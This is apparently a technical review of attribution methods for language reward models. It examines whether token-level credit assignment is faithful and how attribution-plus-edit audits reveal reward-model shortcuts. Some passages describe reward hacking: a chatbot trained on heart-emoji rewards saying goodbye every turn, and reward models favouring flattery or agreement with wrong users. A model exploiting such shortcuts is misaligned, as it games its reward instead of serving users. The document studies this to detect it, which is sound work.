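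The rule for combining token attributions into sentence scores can change which sentence ranks first. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and the response is "Sure. Paris, idiot." Its four tokens, not counting the full stops, have attributions of 0.5 for "Sure", 1.5 for "Paris", 0 for the comma and −0.9 for "idiot".

| Rule | "Sure" | "Paris, idiot" | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.6 | "Paris, idiot" |
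| Mean | 0.5 | 0.2 | "Sure" |
| Strength | 0.5 | 1.39 | "Paris, idiot" |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.25 | "Sure" |

If the insult were worth −1.1 instead, "Sure" would also have the higher sum, although the strength of "Paris, idiot" would rise to 1.5. For a reward model, it seems best to report the number of tokens and the separate positive and negative totals, here +1.5 and −0.9. Readers can calculate all four measures from these and still see the effects of both the correct answer and the insult.

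Both of the new measures still depend on length. A segment four times as long as another, with equally large token attributions, has twice the strength. Consistency tends to fall with length. A one-token segment always has a consistency of 1, while random attributions give about 0.2 for 25 tokens and 0.1 for 100. A consistency of 0.3 is therefore unremarkable in a short phrase but suggests a real common direction in a long paragraph.

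Wang and colleagues select important segments by taking the strongest ones until they cover 70 percent of the total strength, then dropping any with a consistency above 0.8. They found that highly consistent segments often just restate an answer. A developer auditing a reward model would want to keep such segments, since a paragraph of flattery that raises the score throughout is a likely shortcut.

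The method picked out segments that mattered more. When the model had to answer after each segment in turn, its rate of correct answers rose more after the selected segments than after the others. About 30 to 40 percent of the segments accounted for 80 percent of the total attribution strength. But the results depend on where the text is split. Wang and colleagues split it at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and a broader list of phrases raised the average number of segments from 22.5 to 33.5.

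Some researchers prefer integrated gradients to leave-one-out because deleting an early segment barely changes the score while the later text that builds on it stays in place. This is a fair criticism of leave-one-out, but integrated gradients doesn't show what the language model would have written without the segment either. Its advantage is that it fades out all segments together, so redundant ones can share the credit.

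### Evidence from reward models

The tests on film reviews, true-or-false questions and mathematics all used language models that classify or generate text, and nobody appears to have repeated them on a scalar reward model. The arithmetic of dilution and rounding applies to any score, but a developer would have to measure how much these effects distort attributions in a particular reward model.

*LongRM* (2025) compares integrated gradients with attention in reward modelling with very long inputs. Some tokens with high integrated-gradients values received little attention, which the paper interprets as the model failing to attend to informative text. However, the two methods may measure different things, as they do in other language models. The paper also evaluates generative judges. In one test, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell to nearly zero at 128,000 tokens, so even a perfect attribution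 would usually be explaining a wrong verdict.

Wu and colleagues limit dilution by dividing the reward for one reasoning step at a time. With R as the step's reward and w as a token's share of the step's total absolute attribution, each token receives

R + 0.5·w·R.

In a 100-token step, the average share is 0.01, so the average token gets 1.005R. Gradient-based attributions can be noisy, and the first term keeps their errors from dominating the reward.

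*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) provides the closest evidence on scalar scores. It argues that a single token often has too little meaning to be scored on its own, and that even people would struggle to label one. Its model scores each sentence by the change in prefix score from the sentence's start to its end. Adding these changes with equal weights would give an ordinary reward model, so the model learns a separate weight for each sentence. It beat an ordinary reward model by 2.7 percent on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models prefer the better of two responses. That makes sentences a practical unit for reward modelling, but the benchmark doesn't test whether rewriting a sentence would change the score by the amount the model assigns to it.

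## Does better training show that the attributions are right?

The main practical use of token attributions is as token-level rewards. Dividing a response's score among its tokens should make it easier for the learning algorithm to work out which ones were responsible for the score. Several papers report better language models as a result. These improvements don't show that the attributions are right, because spreading a reward over a response can help even when the shares don't reflect how much each token contributed.

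### What spreading a reward does by itself

PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict at each token how much reward is still to come. PPO then reinforces a token if the reward from that point on exceeds the prediction. These predictions are hard to make when the whole score comes at the last token.

Suppose scores have a variance of 1, and the value model knows only how far into the response it is. If the whole score is given at the end, the model's average squared error is 1 at every position. If every token gets an equal share, half the score remains at the midpoint, so the average squared error there is a quarter. Averaged over the response, it is a third. Equal shares therefore cut the value model's loss by two thirds, although they contain no information about which words matter.

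Chan et al. and Koo et al. both found much lower value losses with their token rewards than with the ordinary reward, and both rightly count this as a benefit. But splitting the reward equally among the tokens should achieve a good part of the same reduction.

### Attention shares against equal shares

Chan and colleagues tested equal shares. The table shows the average reward during training, so a method can do well by learning faster or by reaching a higher final reward.

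| Task | Score at the end | Equal shares | Attention shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In the dialogue task, a 7-billion-parameter language model learned from a reward model trained on the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF. Dividing the reward among tokens by attention gained 0.77 points over the ordinary reward, and dividing it equally gained 0.66, or 86 percent as much. An automatic judge preferred the attention-trained model to the ordinary one 69 percent of the time, but Chan and colleagues report no such comparison for the model trained with equal shares, which might have done nearly as well. For summaries, the differences are within the margin of error.

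The film review experiment is the best evidence that where the reward is placed matters. Dividing the reward equally among tokens did worse than the ordinary reward, while dividing it by the reward model's attention weights reached the ordinary method's best result in less than half as many steps. The source of the weights also made a difference, since when Chan and colleagues took them from the language model being trained, the results were only about as good as with the ordinary reward. But the reward in this task came from a sentiment classifier, not from a model trained on preferences.

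When Chan and colleagues required longer film reviews, of up to 160 tokens, ordinary training became unstable and often lost a good policy (a way of choosing tokens) after finding it. Training stayed stable with every method that spread the reward across the tokens, including giving each token an equal share.

### The best policy stays the same for any weights

Chan and colleagues prove that a language model that is optimal for their token rewards is also optimal for the original score. This is reassuring for training, but it isn't evidence that the attributions are right.

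The proof relies on a 1999 theorem about reward shaping. Let Φ be any function of the text so far. The theorem says that adding Φ(text after the token) − Φ(text before it) to each token's reward doesn't change which policy is best. Chan and colleagues choose

Φ(first k tokens) = r · (α₁ + … + α_k),

where r is the final score and α_i is token i's share of the attention. The addition for token k is then α_k·r, which is exactly its attention reward.

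However, r and the α_i depend on the finished response, and the first k tokens don't determine how a randomly sampled response will end. Strictly, then, Φ isn't a function of the text so far. A simpler argument rescues the result. The shares sum to 1, so

Σ_i α_i r = r · Σ_i α_i = r.

Each response earns the same total as before. If the shares come on top of the original score, it earns 2r. Either way, the ranking of policies by average reward doesn't change. (Doubling the reward does weaken the penalty for drifting from the original model, unless the penalty doubles too. Chan and colleagues kept the total constant in their experiments.)

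The argument uses only the fact that the α_i sum to 1, so it doesn't show whether the attributions are correct. It would hold equally well for random weights that sum to 1, or for weights that assign the entire reward to the commas. Koo and colleagues prove a similar result for SHAP, LIME and other additive attributions, and it has the same limitation.

### Correct attributions can train the wrong behaviour

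The proof also doesn't guarantee that PPO will find the best policy. PPO credits a token only with the rewards at that token and after it, which normally makes sense because an action can't change earlier rewards. But when an attribution method computes rewards from the whole response, later tokens can change the rewards of earlier ones.

In an example with the toy scorer, r = 2·min(1, a + b) + 0.5c, a language model has already written a courteous opening and can now add either the fact or a courteous closing. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value, both measured from the empty response, give the same attributions.

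| What comes second | Reward for the opening | Reward for the second part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Closing | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Adding the fact gives the better response, but the closing itself gets a larger reward. If the language model chooses each half the time, the value model learns to predict a reward of 0.75 after the opening. The closing's reward is 0.25 above that and the fact's is 0.25 below, so PPO makes the closing more likely. Adding the closing also halves the opening's reward, but PPO doesn't count that loss against the closing.

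If the whole score were given at the end, PPO would compare 2.5 with 2 and learn to add the fact. Using differences between prefix scores would also work if each prefix were scored as a complete response, because the fact would then earn 0.5 and the closing 0. Crediting every token with the response's total reward would fix the problem too, but would make dividing the score pointless.

An attribution can reasonably explain a finished response's score and still be a bad training reward, and the reverse is also possible.

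### SHAP, LIME and a search for the best mixture

Koo and colleagues turn each token's SHAP or LIME value φ_i into a share of the score with the softmax function:

share_i = e^(φ_i) / Σ_j e^(φ_j).

The shares are positive and sum to 1, so a word that lowers the score still gets a positive share of a positive score. Softmax can also make the shares nearly equal. If the values in a long response run from −0.1 to 0.1, the largest share is only about 1.22 (e^0.2) times the smallest. Training with such shares would be close to training with equal shares, which Koo and colleagues didn't test.

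They then use Bayesian optimisation to choose how much of the reward to divide according to each attribution and how much to leave at the end. A statistical model predicts the reward each mixture will produce on held-out prompts, and they use its predictions to pick a promising mixture to try next. They run 25 trials, training the language model on 80 samples in each.

The table shows results for two datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. Win rates are the length-adjusted percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model to the model before reinforcement learning. MT-Bench is a separate test of multi-turn conversation, and its scores here are for the UltraFeedback models.

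| Token reward | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, UltraFeedback | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at the end | 48.7 | 57.6 | 7.17 |
| Attention | 51.4 | 61.4 | 7.28 |
| SHAP | 54.0 | 53.8 | 7.81 |
| LIME | 54.4 | 59.2 | 7.28 |
| SHAP, with search | 55.8 | 60.8 | 7.37 |
| LIME, with search | 57.6 | 56.7 | 7.59 |
| SHAP and LIME, with search | 56.3 | 64.8 | 7.61 |
| All three, with search | 51.0 | 59.6 | 7.38 |

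The language model trained with plain SHAP has the best MT-Bench score in the table and the worst win rate on UltraFeedback. The accuracy of SHAP's attributions of the reward model's scores can't depend on which test the language model takes afterwards, so at least one of these results is a poor guide to it.

The search doesn't help consistently either. It raised SHAP's win rate on UltraFeedback but lowered LIME's. Adding attention to the mixture of SHAP and LIME made every result worse, even though the search could have given attention a weight of zero. Koo and colleagues suggest that 25 trials were too few for the larger search. Keeping the best of 25 mixtures might help somewhat even with random attributions, and running the search on random attributions would show how much.

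### Gradient weights within reasoning steps

Wu and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, though with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. They train language models with GRPO, an algorithm that doesn't use a value model. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, compares each response's reward with the group's average, and gives every token in a response the same credit. Their method, P2T ("process to token"), adds a token reward to that credit, using the first-order gradient estimate of how the score would change if a neutral token replaced each word.

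For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was as follows.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correctness of the final answer | 48.0% |
| With the step reward added | 50.6% |
| With token weights as well | 53.8% |

The last two rows use the same process reward model, so access to a second model can't explain the 3.2-point difference between them. P2T gives each token the full step reward R plus 0.5 times its share of R. With equal shares, every token in a long step would get almost exactly R, so the middle row is nearly a test of equal shares. P2T therefore seems to beat equal shares, and the improvement must come mainly from a few tokens with large weights.

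Replacing the factor of 0.5 with 0.25, 0.75 or 1 gave accuracies of 53.5, 53.4 and 53.2 percent. It is odd that adding token weights with a factor of 0.25 raised accuracy by 2.9 points but quadrupling that factor hardly changed it. Wu and colleagues interpret this as robustness. It could also mean that random variation between training runs accounts for part of the gain, and they report only one figure for each setting.

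Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, trained models to write database queries with a variant of GRPO and repeated the training with different random seeds. The standard deviation of average accuracy across seeds was 1.66 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.27 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. The tasks differ, but a gap of about one point between two single runs doesn't mean much without repeats.

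P2T's results also depend on the neutral token.

| Neutral token | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Padding | 53.8% |
| Average of the vocabulary | 52.5% |
| Zero vector | 51.4% |
| End-of-turn marker | 50.3% |

Token weights computed with the end-of-turn marker were no better than the step reward alone. Wu and colleagues argue that this marker affects the reward model's judgment because it signals a completed response, and that the zero vector and the average are artificial inputs the model never saw in training. If the differences hold up in repeated runs, they show that training is sensitive to the weights and that padding gives the most useful attributions for this purpose, but not that those attributions are the most accurate.

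An attribution method can describe the reward model less accurately and still train a better language model. A signed version of P2T gives extra reward to tokens that raise the step's score and takes some away from tokens that lower it. In a step with a positive reward, the unsigned version gives extra credit to influential tokens even if they lowered the score. This is plainly a worse description of the reward model, yet the language model trained with it reached 53.8 percent, compared with 52.6 for the signed version. Wu and colleagues suggest that the signed version did worse because the positive and negative terms don't balance within a step.

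That finding needs checking, because the two published versions of the paper use the same numbers for different comparisons. In the October 2026 version, Wu and colleagues report 52.6 for signed weights and 53.8 for unsigned weights. In the June 2026 conference version, they report 52.6 for the plain gradient estimate and 53.8 for integrated gradients. They also compute the weights differently in the conference version, with a softmax of the signed values, but report the same benchmark results.

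P2T also isn't guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Every token gets the full step reward plus its share, so the rewards in a 100-token step add up to 100.5R, and those in a longer step add up to more.

### Gradients from a judge's verdict

*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a generative judge. The judge reads a response and one criterion, such as whether an answer about malaria advises seeing a doctor, and outputs "True" or "False". The method computes the gradient of the log-probability of that verdict with respect to each token of the response and multiplies it by the token's embedding. It converts the results into shares with a softmax and uses them to divide the points for each criterion the response meets among the tokens. The judge is a frozen copy of the language model, taken before training.

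The table gives results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on four sets of medical and scientific questions, graded by a larger model. Two rows are for methods that use only the size of the gradient, measured either as the sum of the absolute values of its entries or as its Euclidean length.

| Training reward | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
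| None (before training) | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 | 34.3 |
| One reward per response | 39.5 | 32.7 | 53.1 | 41.6 | 41.7 |
| Gradient size, absolute values | 38.7 | 33.1 | 55.6 | 37.8 | 41.3 |
| Gradient size, length | 38.0 | 34.5 | 54.9 | 40.0 | 41.9 |
| Gradient times embedding | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 | 44.6 |

Weighting by gradient times embedding adds about 3 points over ordinary GRPO, while the two weightings by gradient size bring no clear improvement. These comparisons use the GRPO scores from Zhang and colleagues' main results, shown in the second row above. Zhang and colleagues conclude that all three weightings beat ordinary GRPO, but in their comparison of the three, the row labelled ordinary GRPO repeats the untrained model's scores.

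The corrected comparison is better evidence that the weights matter, because all three versions used the same method to spread the reward over the tokens and only one helped much. It still doesn't isolate the effect of where the reward is placed. Softmax is sensitive to the scale of its inputs, so one version may have concentrated the reward on a few tokens while another spread it almost evenly.

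A further complication is that the training method gives early tokens more credit than late ones, whatever the attribution method finds. It computes each token's credit by adding up the rewards from that token to the end of the response, then subtracting the average of these sums over all the tokens in the group. Suppose two four-token responses score 1 and 0, and the first response's point is split equally among its tokens. Its tokens have sums of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, while the other response's are all 0. The average is 0.31, so the last token of the better response is below average and training makes it less likely. Training with equal shares would isolate the effect of favoring early tokens, but Zhang and colleagues don't report such a run.

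They also applied the method to a reward model that gives mathematical solutions a scalar score, which is closer to the reward models of interest here. The trained language model solved 77.6 percent of the problems in MATH500, a standard benchmark, compared with 76.0 percent for the best of three methods based on process reward models. However, the last token also received the reward model's full score, and they did not test that score alone, so the gain could come from the reward model rather than the attribution.

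### Gains from weights that partly follow position

A method can improve training even when its token weights partly reflect position rather than meaning. *GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) uses no reward model. It measures how sensitive the probability of a language model's own final answer is to each token of its reasoning, and scales that token's credit accordingly. Average accuracy across five models and six mathematics benchmarks was 3.6 points higher than with GRPO.

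Yet the weights were highest in the first and last tenths of the reasoning. Pala and colleagues say that tokens there receive strong gradients regardless of their meaning, because every later token can attend to the first tokens, and the last tokens come right before the answer.

Most of the benefit also came from weighting tokens in wrong solutions. For Qwen3-4B, ordinary GRPO reached 55.2 percent. Weighting tokens only in wrong solutions raised this to 58.9 percent, while weighting them only in correct solutions lowered it to 53.3 percent. Pala and colleagues infer that their weights locate errors better than they locate the steps that make a solution work. They also found higher weights in the middle of wrong solutions than in the middle of correct ones, which is consistent with this.

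But the gain may have a simpler explanation. The method sets the weight of the final answer's tokens by hand to 5, the maximum, while a typical token has a weight of 1. A wrong answer therefore gets five times the usual penalty. Training with that rule alone would show how much of the gain it explains.

### The missing controls

Testing whether an attribution puts the reward on useful tokens requires changing only the reward's placement, and four replacement rewards would help with this.

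| Replacement | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | The total reward | All differences between tokens |
| Shuffled shares | The total and how concentrated it is | The match between shares and tokens |
| Average share for each position | The total and any trend from beginning to end | The response's own words |
| Shares from a different reward model | Words that matter to reward models in general | What is specific to this reward model |

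Shuffling is the most important of these controls, and it is easy. The program computes the attributions as usual, then randomly reassigns the shares among the response's tokens. If training works as well as before, the gain came from spreading or concentrating the reward rather than from finding the right words. Chan et al., Koo et al., Wu et al. and Zhang et al. all omit this control. The closest test is the noise test of RED, the method based on prefix scores. In that test, noisy token rewards still beat the ordinary reward.

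Each version also needs several training runs and the same amount of tuning. The method of Zhai and colleagues would suit such a test well because its weights average 1 within each response, so shuffling them would change only which tokens get which weights. However, the method doesn't attribute a reward model's score. It finds the relevant tokens by running a response through the language model with and without the information used to check it.

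If training with an attribution's shares worked better than training with the same shares shuffled among the tokens, that would be evidence that the attribution finds tokens worth reinforcing. It wouldn't show that the sizes or signs are right, or that rewriting a passage would change the score by the predicted amount, because a training reward only has to push the language model in a useful direction.

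Faithfulness can even be a disadvantage when the reward model has a shortcut. Token rewards that gave all the credit to the toy scorer's fact would misdescribe the scorer, but they might well train a more accurate language model, which an outside judge would probably prefer. Measuring success with the reward model's own score avoids this problem. It doesn't avoid the problem with the redundant closing, where attributions that add up correctly led to the wrong choice in training.

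Training runs are also an expensive way to test attributions, compared with editing a few hundred responses and scoring them again.

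## What have attributions revealed about reward model shortcuts?

Developers can also use attributions to look for shortcuts before training starts. An attribution can only suggest a shortcut, so someone then has to test for it by editing the input. Researchers have done this for learned reward functions in simple games and for automatic essay scorers, but often not for language reward models.

### Rewards in games

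Michaud and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward in games whose true reward they knew. In one game, an agent moves around a grid and earns 1 point when it covers a goal block, which starts in one of two corners. The network receives one picture from before each move and one from after it. The true reward depends on both, because the first picture shows where the goal is and the second shows whether the agent covers it. Yet the gradients were much larger for the second picture.

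Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal block appeared anywhere in the second picture, and 1 otherwise. To test this, they made pictures that never occur in the game.

| Edited picture | Correct reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, one of which the agent has reached | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goal blocks | 1 | Negative |

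The edits confirmed the shortcut, but it did little harm. In a version of the game with goals in both corners, the network gave a reward of about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 otherwise. Agents trained on these wrong values did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward, probably because reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one.

For the Atari game Seaquest, Michaud and colleagues blurred one region of the screen at a time and recorded the change in predicted reward. Blurring the on-screen score counter changed the prediction most. Removing the counter made the predictions much noisier, which confirmed that the network relied on it. Removing it had no effect in Breakout, where the counter updates one step too late to reveal the reward.

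The effect on training was again less clear. Agents trained on the learned Seaquest reward earned 712 points with the counter on screen and 540 without it. But agents trained on the true reward also scored lower without the counter, 934 points compared with 1,746, so these results don't show that the shortcut caused the drop.

Michaud and colleagues also tried integrated gradients and Shapley values, which performed poorly in this setting. They warn that even the methods that worked may fail to reveal a problem.

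### Essays as word soup

Automatic essay scorers are closer to language reward models because they also turn a long text into one number, although they learn from human grades instead of comparisons. Parekh and colleagues computed integrated gradients for two of them, SkipFlow and MANN. SkipFlow has a component meant to measure coherence, and MANN compares each essay with graded examples stored in memory. Most of the tests below used stories by high-school students, graded from 0 to 30.

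The attributions suggested that a minority of the words determined the grade. Parekh and colleagues tested this by deleting words, starting with those that had the smallest attributions. On average, SkipFlow's grade was within 1 point of the original with 31 percent of an essay's words, and MANN's was with 51.5 percent. In one example, the 40 percent of words with the largest attributions formed an incoherent text. SkipFlow gave it 21 points, one more than the full essay, and MANN gave both versions 18.

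Word order also mattered little. Shuffling all the words in an essay changed SkipFlow's grade by about 7 percent and MANN's by about 1 percent. Parekh and colleagues call this "word-soup" scoring, and the edits support that description well for SkipFlow.

MANN's results are harder to interpret. Deleting every word lowered its grade by only about 6 points on average, so half the words had to recover just 5 of them. This small drop also casts doubt on Parekh and colleagues' all-zero baseline, which assumes a score of 0 for an empty essay.

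In one study, deleting the 20 percent of words with the smallest attributions changed MANN's grades by less than 1 percent, whereas an earlier study found a 20 percent drop from deleting a similar number at random. But 20 percent of the grade range is 6 points, which is about how far grades would fall if every word were deleted, so the two studies may have used different essays or measures. Random deletions from the same essays would give a fairer comparison.

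Parekh and colleagues also added false statements, such as "the world is flat". When the statement came first, about 70 percent of its words ranked in the top fifth of the essay by attribution. In their example, SkipFlow's grade rose from 24 to 25 and MANN's stayed at 18. They conclude that false facts raise the score, but a 1-point rise is weak evidence for that. Adding a true sentence of the same length would show whether falsehood makes a difference. The example does suggest that neither scorer penalizes an obvious falsehood.

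MANN's attributions were negative for "legerdemain" and "propinquity" in computer-generated nonsense essays. This suggests that the model penalizes obscure words, contrary to the suspicion that essay scorers reward them. Parekh and colleagues didn't report replacing those words with common ones, so this remains untested.

### "Alcohol" or "calm"?

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) applied SHAP and LIME to a language reward model trained on HH-RLHF. In their main example, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel much better. The preferred response says that the user seems to drink to calm down, and suggests deep breaths or mindfulness instead. The rejected response expresses pleasure that the user enjoys alcohol and asks how they feel without it.

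These are the values reported for the preferred response. A dash means that Oprea and Bâra don't report one.

| Word | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| alcohol | +0.7175 | 0.0783 |
| mindfulness | +0.2897 | 0.0721 |
| using | +0.2897 | – |
| breaths | +0.2038 | 0.0573 |
| deep | +0.2038 | – |
| stressed | +0.1676 | 0.0596 |
| calm | – | 0.0870 |
| emotions | −0.1485 | – |

The two methods use different scales, but their rankings can be compared. SHAP ranks "alcohol" first by a wide margin, while LIME ranks "calm" first and "alcohol" a close second. A developer might suspect from SHAP alone that the model rewards mentions of the topic, or from LIME alone that it rewards soothing language.

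In the rejected response, the methods even disagree about signs. SHAP gives "drink" −0.1410 and "enjoying" −0.0329, while LIME gives them +0.0031 and +0.0075.

SHAP's equal values for "using" and "mindfulness", and for "deep" and "breaths", are also suspicious because the words in each pair are neighbours. The software may have treated each pair as one unit and split the credit equally. If so, the value for "using" doesn't mean that word by itself raises the reward score.

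SHAP gave "alcohol" a positive value both in a response that discourages drinking and in the rejected response (+0.1355), which welcomes the drinking. Oprea and Bâra explain the first value by saying that the word appears in a helpful, corrective context. That is plausible, but a model that rewards any mention of the user's topic could also produce positive values in both responses.

Oprea and Bâra don't report any edits that would distinguish between these explanations, but two simple ones would help. The first replaces "alcohol" with "drinking", which keeps the meaning. If the score hardly changes, the specific word isn't important. The second keeps "alcohol" but reverses the advice, recommending it over deep breaths. If the score stays high, the model is probably rewarding the topic, and if it drops sharply, the advice matters.

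### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score single tokens as complete answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every token in each model's vocabulary, about 128,000 for Llama 3 models and 256,000 for Gemma 2 models. This requires no baseline or approximation, because each result is an actual score.

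The models differed a lot, even when they came from the same developer. One developer's Gemma 2 model gave its highest score to "LOVE", while its Llama 3.2 model gave its highest to "freedom". The Gemma model's lowest-scoring tokens were mostly slurs and words about violence, and the Llama model's were mostly fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups.

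Christian and colleagues then compared the models' rankings with a human ranking based on 1.8 million choices between pairs of items on a public website. The models agreed more with each other (average Kendall's τ of 0.55) than with people (0.29). Humans ranked "Black people" around 200th of some 7,500 items, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues suspect that the names of such groups appear disproportionately in the harmful responses that labelers rejected.

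Changing the question partly tests whether a word's low score depends on what was asked. In a search for low-scoring two-token answers, "Jews" appeared with a code fragment for both the "greatest thing" and the "worst thing". A low score makes sense for the "worst thing", since the answer would be hateful. Low scores for both suggest that the model penalizes the word regardless of the question.

The score of a one-word answer doesn't show how that word would affect a long response, because the model has almost no context for it. The same word could be harmless in a history lesson. To test for a shortcut, a developer could write full responses that differ only in which group they name and compare the scores.

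A word preference may also come from the language model a reward model is built on, rather than from the comparisons used to train it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that reward models built on Llama favour words about agency, while those built on Gemma favour words about communion, or connection with others. The underlying language models already had the same biases, so cleaning up the comparison data might not remove them.

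### Properties and internal features

Some shortcuts, such as a preference for length, have no particular location in the text. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, therefore applied SHAP to properties of whole responses. They annotated 84 properties, including complexity, politeness and whether the response complied with the request. They also trained a small reward model repeatedly on different parts of each of two datasets, so that every comparison was in the training data for some runs and not for others.

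A separate network then used differences between two responses' properties to predict how well the reward model would rank them, and SHAP divided that prediction among the properties. On unseen comparisons, the reward models did worse when people had preferred a less complex response or a refusal. In the dataset with responses from 21 language models, the strongest predictor was which model had written each response.

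Verhoeven and colleagues describe these results as associations, not causes. They applied SHAP to the separate network, which accounted for 52 percent of the variation on unseen comparisons in one dataset and 38 percent in the other. Properties can also overlap. Refusals are often short, for example, so an apparent preference for compliance could partly be a preference for longer responses. The researchers didn't edit responses to separate the two.

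He and colleagues generated explanations for 50 response pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, kept those that passed tests using paired edits, and grouped them into six suspected shortcuts, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Fine-tuning on data designed to counter these shortcuts improved three reward models on two tests of bias. This suggests the shortcuts apply beyond the original 50 pairs.

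A sparse autoencoder can help find such properties inside the network. This small additional network learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few features out of thousands. Many features correspond to something recognizable, such as web addresses. An experiment on a reward model with about 7 billion parameters used gradient estimates to narrow 32,000 features to 300 candidates, then measured how the score changed when each was removed.

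Edits to the text confirmed several of the suspected preferences. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, even though nobody had thanked the model. Agreeing with a user who was wrong also raised the score, and web addresses lowered it.

But removing the matching features usually undid only part of the change. For web addresses, some of the change remained even after removing the five most important features. The edits are therefore good evidence that the reward model has these preferences, but the features only partly explain how it computes them. Some of the test phrases were also unlike anything an assistant would normally write, so the effects may be smaller in ordinary responses.

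### A worked audit of a goodbye

The toy scorer's preference for courtesy has a real counterpart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta to predict whether a user would react to a chatbot's message with a heart emoji. They used it, along with reward models for helpfulness and safety, to train language models. The share of responses containing "bye" was 0.72 percent without the heart reward, 2.0 percent when the heart reward had a moderate weight and 2.8 percent when it had a high weight. In some conversations, the model trained with the high weight said goodbye at every turn.

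Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received a heart in the training data, because users often gave one at the end of a conversation. Han and colleagues discovered the problem by reading the trained model's responses. Attributing the reward model's scores to tokens and then testing edits to the text might have revealed it before that model was trained.

Here is an example of such an audit, with invented scores. A user who is still planning a trip asks when the last train leaves. The response gives the correct time and ends with "Bye! Have a lovely day!" The reward model gives it 3.0, and integrated gradients attributes 0.8 points of that to the closing. The developer suspects that the reward model favours a warm goodbye even when the conversation isn't over, and tests this with four edits.

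| Edit | Result that supports the hypothesis | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the goodbye with a neutral sentence of the same length | The score falls by about 0.8 | The score hardly changes |
| Reword the goodbye but keep it equally warm | The score hardly changes | The score falls, so the exact words matter |
| Change the user's message so that the user is leaving, then repeat the first edit | The score falls by about as much as before | The score falls much more than before, so the context matters |
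| Keep the goodbye but give the wrong time | The score stays above that of the correct answer with the neutral sentence | The score falls below it, so accuracy matters more |

Suppose the neutral version scores 2.3 and the version with the reworded goodbye scores 2.9. The goodbye then adds about 0.7 points, which is close to its attribution and much more than the 0.1-point effect of rewording. If an answer with the wrong time and a goodbye scores 2.6, it outscores the answer with the correct time and no goodbye. That would be a clear shortcut, because best-of-N sampling would choose the wrong answer from that pair.

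If the neutral sentence leaves the score near 3.0, the developer should also delete the closing. If that lowers the score, the reward model may favour length or any concluding sentence. If it doesn't, another courtesy in the response may be keeping the score up, so the developer should then remove all the courtesies together. If the score still doesn't change, the attribution poorly predicted the effects of these edits, and the developer has no evidence of a shortcut in this response.

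If the goodbye adds 0.7 points when the user is leaving but nothing when the user is still planning, the score depends sensibly on context. If it adds 0.7 points in both cases, people should judge whether it improves the response when the user is still planning.

One response can show only that the problem exists. To find out how common it is, the developer could repeat the edits on a few hundred randomly chosen prompts. Choosing only the responses with the largest attributions would probably exaggerate the average effect. Adding goodbyes to responses that lack them is also useful. If a language model does the editing, RATE's double rewriting can reduce the side effects.

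The games showed that even a confirmed shortcut may have little effect on training. One way to estimate the effect with little compute is best-of-N sampling, which here means generating 16 responses to each prompt and selecting the one the reward model scores highest. If 1 percent of all the responses say goodbye too early but 4 percent of the selected ones do, selection makes premature goodbyes four times as common.
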